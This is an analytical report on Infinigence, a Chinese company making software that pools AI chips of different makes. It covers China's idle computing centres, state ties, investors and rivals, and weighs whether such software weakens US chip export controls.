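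Idle capacity is spread very unevenly. *“算力荒”“算力躺”并存怎么破* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper 经济日报, reports that Alibaba's chief executive says almost no card in its cloud is free, and that one leading model developer stopped accepting new subscribers because it was close to its capacity limit. 郭 (2026), a researcher at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, finds in *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”* that centres with Nvidia or Ascend chips are close to fully booked, while most centres with chips from smaller brands stand idle. Local state platforms, traditional data-centre firms and small operators hold most of the unused capacity. The west has 32.6% of the country's AI computing power but, on market estimates, 11% of the demand.

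### What shared software could do about it

Infinigence is best suited to the part of this problem that involves unpopular chips, since customers may rent them once someone else has adapted the models. Scattered sites also need shared software to list the free chips at every site, track which jobs each make can run, send each job and its data to a suitable site, and measure use so that the owner gets paid. Matching jobs to chips is easy only when every site has the same make, and Reuters' sources named the mix of Nvidia and Chinese chips as an obstacle to a planned national cloud service. 郭 reports that linking different chips still causes a large loss of efficiency.

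*10个月融资20轮，第三方AI Infra为何越有争议越抢手？*, a November 2026 article from 雷峰网, gives the clearest sign that computing centres want such a product. It reports that some provincial projects with capacity spread over several regions and suppliers want one system to manage it all without depending on a single large cloud company. The article does not name the provinces or the suppliers they chose.

Software cannot remove the delay caused by distance from customers, though. A signal from some regions takes up to 100 milliseconds to reach Shanghai, where the most demanding services require a delay of no more than 5. The tuning also doesn't have to come from an independent company. 经济日报 describes centres whose staff did not know the chips' software libraries, and where utilisation stayed low until the chipmaker's engineers came in and raised it above 80%. This shows how much tuning matters, but weakens Xia's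 case for leaving it to someone other than the chipmaker.

### The policies the product fits

The state priority closest to Infinigence's business is the national computing network. In June 2025 Chen Yili, an engineer at the industry ministry's think tank, presented a target of linking public computing centres nationwide through standard connections by 2028. He described a cloud whose users "do not need to worry about what chips are at the bottom layer", which is close to Infinigence's own pitch. But the ministry was working with the three state telecom operators to build the network. Peng Cheng Laboratory, which the Guangdong and Shenzhen governments set up, was also already leading a network called C2NET with Huawei. According to MERICS, C2NET combines different kinds of chip.

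Beijing wants every data centre to reach at least 60% use, and it bars new large centres in cities where existing ones run below 50%, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*. This policy also helps Infinigence, because a city that wants to build again has a reason to pay someone to increase use of its existing centres.

The industry ministry went into more technical detail in MIIT's *Notice of the Office of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology* (2025), which invited companies and institutes to take on 22 computing tasks by 2026. Five are largely about using different chips together or supporting several kinds, and a sixth, on optical networks, is partly so:

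| Task | What the ministry asked for |
|---|---|
| 2. Platform for very large models | Trillion-parameter models on several kinds of hardware; training at least 30% more efficient than the mainstream |
| 3. Scheduling across sites | At least five computing centres under one management system |
| 4. All-in-one training and inference system | Chips with at least three different instruction sets |
| 5. Inference on mixed clusters | More than 1,000 accelerators; chip utilisation up by at least 50% |
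| 10. Optical switching | Links between at least three kinds of computing hardware |
| 12. Connected computing centres | More than five national hubs and more than three types of chip |

Infinigence could plausibly have applied for several of these, but the notice was an open call and named no companies. It also came after Infinigence had published its mixed-training method in 2024, so the ministry was asking for something the company already sold.

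Measures that favour domestic chips have a less certain effect. The government has begun directing companies to "use domestic", according to MERICS's *Domestic substitution in AI chips*. Since November 2025 it has also offered electricity subsidies of up to 50% to data centres with Chinese chips, The Strategist reports. Any move away from Nvidia helps Infinigence, but the subsidy doesn't require centres to mix chips, so a centre can collect it by buying only Ascend chips.

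### Investment, research and contracts

Infinigence's best-documented tie is to 清华大学 (Tsinghua University). The university says it licensed some of the patents from Wang Yu's group to Infinigence in December 2023, seven months after the company was founded. The group had applied for more than 40 patents and received more than 20. The deal was what Chinese usage calls an ordinary licence, which leaves the owner free to license others. The university says it then put the technology into the company in March 2025 in return for shares. A public university therefore owns part of Infinigence, but its account does not include the size of the stake.

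State-linked funds invested in the company through its financing rounds. By October 2026 it had raised 4.3 billion yuan, 2.3 billion of it in the latest round, and was preparing to list its shares. 智东西 lists the state investors as including Hangzhou's 杭州高新金投, Zhuhai's 珠海科技产业集团, Xiamen's 国兴投资, two Shanghai funds (徐汇资本 and 孚腾资本), and 国开科创, an arm of the state-owned China Development Bank. The Hangzhou fund jointly led the May 2026 round. Commercial investors include Tencent, Baidu, Lenovo and the venture firms HongShan and Qiming. 智东西 does not give shareholdings, so the size of the state investors' combined stake is unclear. The funding totals are also a little uncertain. A May item that appears beside 证券时报's *无问芯穹：优化即利润；全域协同训练规模将超越10万卡* put funding at over 2.2 billion yuan, and adding the latest 2.3 billion gives more than 4.5 billion. Perhaps the May total already included part of the later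 round.

Local state funds often invest to bring an industry to their city, and they back more than one company. Infinigence's rival Approaching.AI (趋境科技) has money from state-backed funds in Zhejiang province, Hangzhou's Xiaoshan district and Beijing's Zhongguancun, 雷峰网 reports. Yan Jiacheng, a co-founder of the investment firm IO Capital, told the site that some funding in this sector has motives other than profit, such as supply-chain security. Some of Infinigence's investors therefore probably have policy motives, but this is not evidence that the company receives instructions.

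China Mobile and China Telecom are research partners of Infinigence, and China Mobile may also be a competitor. China Mobile's researchers co-wrote HETHUB. By April 2025 China Mobile was presenting mixed training as one of ten of its own technologies, 中国电子报 reported, using chips from five makers and reaching a "training speed-up ratio" of 94.5%. The newspaper does not mention Infinigence, so the system may be their joint work under another name or a separate one. China Telecom took part in the training run between clusters in Hami and Shenzhen. Those are the only computing sites that 智东西 names in connection with Infinigence's work, and it does not say who owns them or whether anyone paid. Infinigence and an arm of the state-owned China Southern Power Grid are also exploring software to predict computing centres' energy use.

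Infinigence probably has contracts with state-owned centres, given how it makes its money, but the published accounts do not identify the centres or the terms. Nothing in 中国电子报's long report on Hangzhou's Ascend centre suggests that Infinigence works there, although the company that runs the centre and the Hangzhou fund that led the May funding round share the name of the city's high-tech zone.

The Shanghai city government's English website republished a China Daily article about the company's 2025 products. This official praise is even weaker evidence of ties to the state, because a city might do the same for any promising local firm.

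On the public record, Infinigence is a private company with state investors and products that the state wants. None of these ties amounts to state direction, such as a controlling shareholding, an assigned role in the national network or an order about what to build. State shareholders can still exert influence in private, and a company that hopes to sell to local governments will follow policy without being told.

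### What the 37,000 petaflops counts

In July 2026 Xia said Infinigence's system for training across sites "covers" (覆盖) 37,000 petaflops of computing power on 16 types of chip, 证券时报 reported. 智东西 writes that the system "reaches" (触达) that much, and TechNode writes in English that a platform "connects" it. The figure makes Infinigence sound like part of the national infrastructure, but its meaning depends on the verb, and "connects" sounds much more like a description of one machine.

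The 37,000 petaflops are not in one machine, and no source describes a training run anywhere near that size. HETHUB lists a Huawei chip at 320 trillion operations a second. At that speed, 37,000 petaflops would take about 116,000 accelerators, a scale that Xia still described as a future aim. The number would be smaller with faster chips, or if the company's figure measures speed at lower precision, but the company does not specify the precision.

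The figure is also the sum of peak speeds at centres Infinigence does not own. Those centres would deliver about 11,000 petaflops if they ran at the national average utilisation of 30%. Infinigence has not published their actual utilisation, how much of their work runs through its software, or whether other companies' systems have access to the same chips.

China had 2,185,000 petaflops of AI computing power in June 2026, by 郭's count, so Infinigence's system reaches about 1.7% of it. The national computing network had connected about 70%, according to 虎嗅网, or some 40 times as much, and the two quite likely overlap. Most AI centres are still poorly used, so connecting them evidently does little to increase their use. Reaching 1.7% is a lot for a three-year-old start-up, but the national system would keep running without it.

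### Rivals, and investors' doubts

SiliconFlow (硅基流动), founded three months after Infinigence, also sells tokens generated on mixed chips, and software that manages such chips in a customer's own data centre. SiliconFlow's listing application (2026) to the Hong Kong exchange cites market research that ranks it first in the world by the number of chips and models supported, so supporting 16 types of chip does not clearly put Infinigence ahead. The same research ranks SiliconFlow as the largest independent token supplier in China in 2025, with 1.5% of the market. Infinigence's share was smaller if the researchers counted it as independent. Infinigence's fortyfold growth up to July 2026 may have put it ahead, since SiliconFlow's daily traffic grew only about three and a half times between December and April. Outsiders cannot tell without absolute figures from Infinigence.

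Both are far smaller than the large internet companies. SiliconFlow processed about 0.58 trillion tokens a day in April 2026. ByteDance's Doubao models were processing more than 120 trillion a day by the start of that month, according to an item on 证券时报's site.

SiliconFlow's accounts are also the best available evidence on the economics of this business. In 2025 it had revenue of 55.3 million yuan and a loss of 345.5 million. Share-based pay and interest on investors' redemption rights made up 158 million of the loss, but the core business also lost money. Its public cloud, which sells tokens and reserved capacity, had a gross margin of minus 119%, meaning that each yuan of sales cost 2.19 yuan to deliver. Software installed at customers' own sites had a margin of plus 82.5%. Infinigence has published no accounts and may do better, but if its costs are similar, work for computing centres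 is worth more to it than the token factory it advertises.

The large cloud companies can do this work themselves. Zheng (2025) reported in *Tencent Cloud Is Now Fully Compatible With All Major China-Made Chips* that Tencent Cloud's mixed-chip platform supported all mainstream Chinese chips by September 2025. Tencent is also an investor in Infinigence, so it benefits even if a customer chooses Infinigence over Tencent Cloud.

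Investors disagree about whether independent suppliers will last. 雷峰网 counted 20 funding rounds at eight of these companies in the first ten months of 2026, and interviewed several investors, who appear under pseudonyms. One, "Chang Le", calls the business a transitional product of the early years of large models, and expects open-source tools and the model developers' own engineers to replace it. "Wang Ming" disagrees, because he expects small companies to keep buying cheap inference and large internet companies to keep outsourcing some of the work of building and running clusters. But he warns that a platform without steady large customers may accumulate computing power that it cannot sell. "He Dong" thinks the independents will survive with a small share of the market.

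Another investor told the site that some small companies have to use independent providers because the big clouds keep their best GPUs for large customers. The independents will lose that advantage when the shortage ends. Yan gives a stronger reason, which is that some customers, including the provincial computing centres, do not want to depend on one large cloud company, however much capacity it has. These customers are probably Infinigence's best long-term market, but they tie its prospects to local governments whose centres are mostly losing money.

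## Does software for mixing chips weaken the export controls?

A rough formula separates what the US controls limit from what software can change:

usable computing power = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × share of time in use

The controls limit the first two terms, but Infinigence's software can raise utilisation, the share of peak speed that a chip reaches while it is working. It can also raise the share of time in use, if getting customers' models to run well on the chips attracts more work. HETHUB's tests showed that mixing chips slightly lowers utilisation, so any gain from mixing has to come from chips that would otherwise be idle or too few to be useful.

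### Infinigence's figures in Nvidia chips

Analysts usually compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would do the same arithmetic. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, puts an H100's peak at 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and 1,979 trillion in 8-bit.

HETHUB's 768-chip cluster reached about 39 petaflops. If an H100 achieves 40% of its 16-bit peak in training, it delivers about 0.4 petaflops, so the cluster matched about 100 H100s. The equivalent would be about 130 H100s at 30% of peak, or 80 at 50%.

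Infinigence's 37,000 petaflops equal about 37,000 H100s at peak speed if the company means 16-bit arithmetic, and half that if it means 8-bit. In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Barath Harithas put the largest American training cluster, xAI's in Memphis, at about 100,000 GPUs and expected clusters of 300,000 to 500,000 to follow. The Memphis figure is old by now, but even by that standard, HETHUB's cluster was about a thousandth of the size, and Infinigence's whole pool, scattered over many sites, would be at most a little over a third.

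Better software could raise the output of China's public computing centres nearly fourfold, though this gain could not be repeated. The centres sold 36.8% of their chip time in 2025, so selling all of it would multiply their output by 2.7. Raising utilisation in training from 35% to 50% would multiply it by another 1.4.

The software also applies to fewer chips than the headlines about idle centres suggest. The 3.8 billion card-hours on offer in 2025 equal about 434,000 accelerators, if each was available all year, and the unsold hours equal 274,000. If those chips were as fast as the Huawei accelerator in HETHUB, which has about a third of an H100's peak speed, the unsold capacity was equivalent to roughly 90,000 H100s.

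### The case that supply decides

Policy analysts have written a lot about how many chips China can make or buy, but very little about software for mixing them. The Tom's Hardware news report *Chinese AI firms mixing different GPUs inside individual AI servers* described companies bundling GPUs from several suppliers to cope with US sanctions, but did not assess the controls. Hardly any analysts seem to have discussed Infinigence by name, so applying their arguments to the company requires inference.

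Epoch AI's 2026 estimate is the most detailed version of the supply argument. Epoch expects Huawei to make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei would then produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6% if Huawei's output is at the top of Epoch's range and Nvidia's is at the bottom. At the expected rate, Nvidia would produce the equivalent of Infinigence's pool in about 14 hours.

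High-bandwidth memory is the tightest limit. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of it before the December 2024 controls took effect. Samsung shipped 7 million of them in the month between the announcement and enforcement. Epoch expects Huawei to use up the stockpile in 2026.

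China is only just starting to produce its own HBM. CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, planned to begin making an advanced type called HBM3E by the end of 2026, but only 20% to 30% of its chips worked, compared with around 70% at South Korea's SK Hynix (Reuters, cited in Popa, 2026, *CXMT to start AI memory production*). In late November, no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, and Huawei was shipping its own without naming the source (Downing, 2026, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*). Epoch estimates that Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, and that smuggling in ten times that supply would raise its output only to 11%.

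Beijing's requests in the 2025 trade talks suggest that the memory controls hurt. Patel and colleagues report that it asked Washington to relax these controls, but did not ask for more access to lithography machines or to the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC. They estimated that Huawei could make over 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026 with enough high-bandwidth memory, and about 300,000 with only the domestic supply. Enough memory would therefore increase production about 17-fold, while software might get four times as much computing from a poorly used centre.

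### The case that China adapts

The opposing argument is that the controls weaken as Chinese companies learn to do without what they cannot buy. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) made this argument in *Whack-a-Chip* after examining the published training code of Hunyuan-Large, a Tencent model that matched the best open models of its day. Tencent trained it on Nvidia's H20, which US rules then allowed, using standard techniques to split the model across many GPUs and let them exchange data directly. Gupta and colleagues concluded that better software can overcome limits on hardware, and that China's biggest hurdle would be writing adequate software for its own chips, which is the kind of software Infinigence sells.

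But the Tencent case is weaker evidence than it looks. Gupta and colleagues put the H20 at three quarters of an H100's performance, whereas ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts its arithmetic performance at about 15% of an H100's. Gupta and colleagues also did not report how many H20s Tencent used, so Tencent may have made up the difference by using more chips. The H20 also runs CUDA, so the case is little guide to how well software can compensate for a Chinese chip's shortcomings.

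Huawei's recent output is better evidence. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They were about right on the domestic HBM supply, which Epoch now thinks will support some 240,000 chips. But Epoch puts the total at 1.5 million, partly because of leftover and smuggled memory and mostly because Huawei designed a chip that doesn't use HBM, the Ascend 950PR, which accounts for half of the total. Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for large-scale inference.

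The controls may also be strengthening Huawei's software. Epoch describes a possible cycle in which the controls push more work onto Huawei's Ascend chips, the work exposes faults, and Huawei fixes them. Meanwhile, Nvidia has lost the Chinese market. Tom's Hardware quoted its chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying, "In China, we have now dropped to zero."

Tang and Tran (2026) argue in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 helps Chinese firms train frontier models in the short term but does not seem to change China's push to replace American technology. By June 2026, H200 shipments had stalled while Beijing steered large companies towards local suppliers, according to eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China* (2026). Nvidia's absence is therefore partly Beijing's choice, and the controls are not solely responsible for the industry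 that replaced it. That industry is also still short of capacity. MERICS noted that the volumes projected for Huawei and its manufacturer SMIC were a fraction of domestic demand.

Critics and supporters of the export controls agree that the controls alone will not stop China's AI development. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that hardware controls alone will not prevent China from developing advanced AI. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (early 2025) supports the controls but concedes that they can "at best slow and disrupt" Chinese efforts. Epoch agrees that they have not stopped Huawei. The two sides disagree about whether the delay is worth the help that the controls give Chinese suppliers. Software for mixing chips matters to this dispute only if it shortens the delay, and its effect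 differs between training and inference.

### Training needs chips in one place

The formula leaves out whether the chips can all work on one job, which matters a great deal in training. Harithas argues that national totals matter less than whether at least one Chinese laboratory can gather enough chips to match the American leaders. In autumn 2024 SemiAnalysis similarly argued that China had enough chips for the world's largest training cluster, but that they were scattered and its biggest known clusters were a third the size of the largest American ones.

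Mixing could in principle weaken the controls most by letting a laboratory combine stocks of chips that are too small on their own, but Chinese developers have gathered large numbers of domestic chips without any reported help from it. If the 50,000 accelerators behind Meituan's LongCat-2.0 were about as fast as the Ascend 910C, which ChinaTalk counts as 0.77 of an H100, that one cluster had roughly the peak speed of Infinigence's entire pool. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, says that ByteDance has also completed the initial training of its Seed-OSS models on domestic chips.

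These runs show how quickly Chinese training has improved. Epoch reports that DeepSeek had earlier tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but went back to Nvidia after Huawei's engineers could not complete a run. But computing power is still scarce. In December 2026, Chi and Xu report, the founder of the Chinese model developer MiniMax rated his company's new M4 model 50 out of 100 and blamed limited computing power. He also said that a redesign had made the model 55 times as efficient as it was two months earlier. If so, the redesign saved far more computing power than mixing chips could.

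Harithas expects a "patchwork approach" to fail once a single frontier model needs millions of GPUs. He was writing about smuggled, downgraded and domestic chips, but his point applies more strongly to mixed clusters, because each additional make of chip adds another boundary where communication is slow. On the published evidence, software for mixing chips has done little to weaken the controls on training.

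### Inference is more exposed

ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* argues that Washington based the controls on the belief that pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, drives AI progress, at a time when inference was becoming central. A provider can serve customers from many separate clusters, so scattering chips hinders inference much less than pre-training.

Splitting inference between chips also weakens the controls on memory. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, which needs less memory bandwidth than decode, and keeps its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which suits decode. Epoch rates each chip at about half an H100, so the 750,000 950PRs expected in 2026 equal about 375,000 H100s, or 43% of Huawei's output. The 950PRs are of limited use for serving large models unless software can pass work from them to chips with faster memory. Infinigence's three-stage inference addresses the same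 handover. Huawei can pair its own chips without help, so Infinigence probably contributes more when a customer wants to pair a 950PR with another maker's chip.

Chinese chips already support a commercial service. On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek released the code of DeepInfer, the inference software it wrote for and uses on a single make of chip, Ascend. Chi and Xu report that, with prompts averaging 98,000 tokens, half of users waited 277 milliseconds or less for the first token, and one Ascend card earned about 118 yuan an hour at off-peak prices.

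Software can also improve inference by more than the fourfold gain calculated above. Epoch cites a test in which the same Nvidia system produced 1,920 tokens a second per GPU with one inference program and 9,228 with another. But American companies can use such improvements too, and on better chips. A gain narrows the gap only if it helps China more. Software for mixing chips does help China more, because American companies rarely need to mix them.

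However, few chips need this help. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese makers other than Huawei had shipped accelerators equivalent to about 204,000 H100s, though some of its figures stop at mid-2025. That is 7% of the computing power available to China. If all of these chips went from unused to fully used, they would add the equivalent of about three days of Nvidia's 2026 production.

### Large systems of one make

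Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them. These systems, called supernodes, were a main theme of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, according to *WAIC 2026 puts China's AI race on supernodes, domestic chips* (Li, 2026). Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 chips, each with a link of about 400 gigabytes a second. HETHUB's links between servers of different makes carried 25 gigabits a second, less than a hundredth as much. The faster links let a supernode split the arithmetic inside a layer across many chips, which a mixed cluster cannot do efficiently across chips of different makes.

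Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is due at the end of 2026 with up to 8,192 chips. Nine of these systems would match the peak speed of Infinigence's pool, but Epoch doubts that they will perform as well as their peak speeds suggest. Nvidia joins only 72 GPUs in a rack, but they can all exchange data with one another at full speed. Huawei has to connect its chips in layers, with 64 in a rack and 1,024 in a pod, and traffic between distant chips shares links that may be congested. Huawei has not published the measurements needed to tell how much this slows the system.

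If supernodes work well, a buyer has less reason to mix chips. Xia replies that several kinds of chip will remain, and the memory shortage provides some support for this. Epoch assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba compete for it. Even Huawei's output for 2026 includes three chips with different memory.

But the variety of chips in China does not guarantee Infinigence a role, because others can also adapt models to them. Chen (2026) reports in *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* that when the AI company SenseTime released a model in November 2026, more than ten Chinese chipmakers had it running on their hardware the same day. Chi and Xu report that FlagOS, free software from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, connects 35 chips from 21 makers and can adapt a new model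 to 12 of them within a day. Infinigence supports 16 kinds of chip. These figures don't measure how well the models run, but adaptation on its own is becoming easier.

### Could Washington control the software?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the export controls rest on the assumption that someone can stop China from combining weaker chips, but they include nothing that does so. Even BIS's density rule does not stop a Chinese data centre from linking the chips it already has.

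A control on mixing software would be very hard to enforce. Infinigence's engineers write its software in China, HETHUB's method is public, and anyone can download FlagOS. Gupta and colleagues note that an American appeals court treated computer code as speech protected by the First Amendment in *Bernstein v. United States*, so limits on publishing AI software could fail in court. Washington could put Infinigence on the Entity List, which might make it harder for the company to support Nvidia and AMD chips. But its software would still work on Huawei's chips, and customers would have another reason to stop using American hardware.

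Washington has more influence over the supply of chips, and the quantities there are much larger:

| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| HETHUB's 768-chip cluster | about 100 | Measured speed; H100 at 40% utilisation |
| Infinigence's pool | about 37,000 | Company's figure, if 16-bit |
| Unsold time in public centres, 2025 | about 90,000 | Chips at a third of an H100 |
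| Chinese makers other than Huawei | about 204,000 | ChinaTalk, shipments to date |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 880,000 | Epoch AI |
| H200 exports at the US cap | 890,000 | IAPS |
| Chips that Chinese firms use remotely | about 1 million | ChinaTalk, range 0.6 to 1.8 million |

The H200 figure comes from IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, which warns that exports at the cap would raise China's processing power by over 250% from its projected 2026 baseline. That baseline must be much smaller than China's total stock, because ChinaTalk counts about 1.8 million H100-equivalents on Chinese soil, and 890,000 H200s would increase that by only about half. Even so, one licensing decision could add ten times as much computing power as filling every idle public centre.

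Remote access is larger still, and Washington has begun to restrict it. In November 2026 Chen reported new restrictions on overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Memory is the other obvious target for controls. As of September 2025 the Chinese memory maker CXMT was not on the Entity List, which Patel and colleagues called a failure that Washington should fix immediately.

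### Is pooled computing power harder to count?

Pooling does not change how many chips China has. ChinaTalk used sales, company filings and reports of smuggling to estimate the total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Most of the uncertainty comes from smuggling and remote access, and pooling increases neither. ChinaTalk proposes making cloud companies identify their customers, which would work whether or not China pools its chips.

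Pooling could hide how the chips are used. Gupta and colleagues worked out from Tencent's code what kind of GPU it had. The code called a communication library that works only with Nvidia chips, used a number format that only recent Nvidia chips support, and turned on a form of data transfer that Nvidia reserves for data-centre models. Software that runs on any make of chip removes the first of these clues. A training run spread over several sites would also lack the single large building and power supply that make a big cluster easy to spot. Harithas already expects China to disguise large clusters, for example at aluminium smelters. Spreading a run over several sites would be another way to disguise it, but would make it much slower.

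The units used to measure computing power currently cause more confusion. Harithas compared China's target of 300 exaflops for its national network with 8,840 exaflops at the major American laboratories, about 30 times as much. But he counted each H100 at 4 petaflops, four times its 16-bit speed in Epoch's figures. If the Chinese target was for 16-bit arithmetic, the American total was about seven times as large.

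Official Chinese totals probably use 16-bit arithmetic. A reader of ChinaTalk's article cited a government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. At 16 bits, that equals 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's independent figure of 1.8 million, while at 8 bits it would equal 0.8 million. Chi and Xu report that the official total had reached 2,592,000 petaflops by September 2026, or about 2.6 million H100s at 16 bits.
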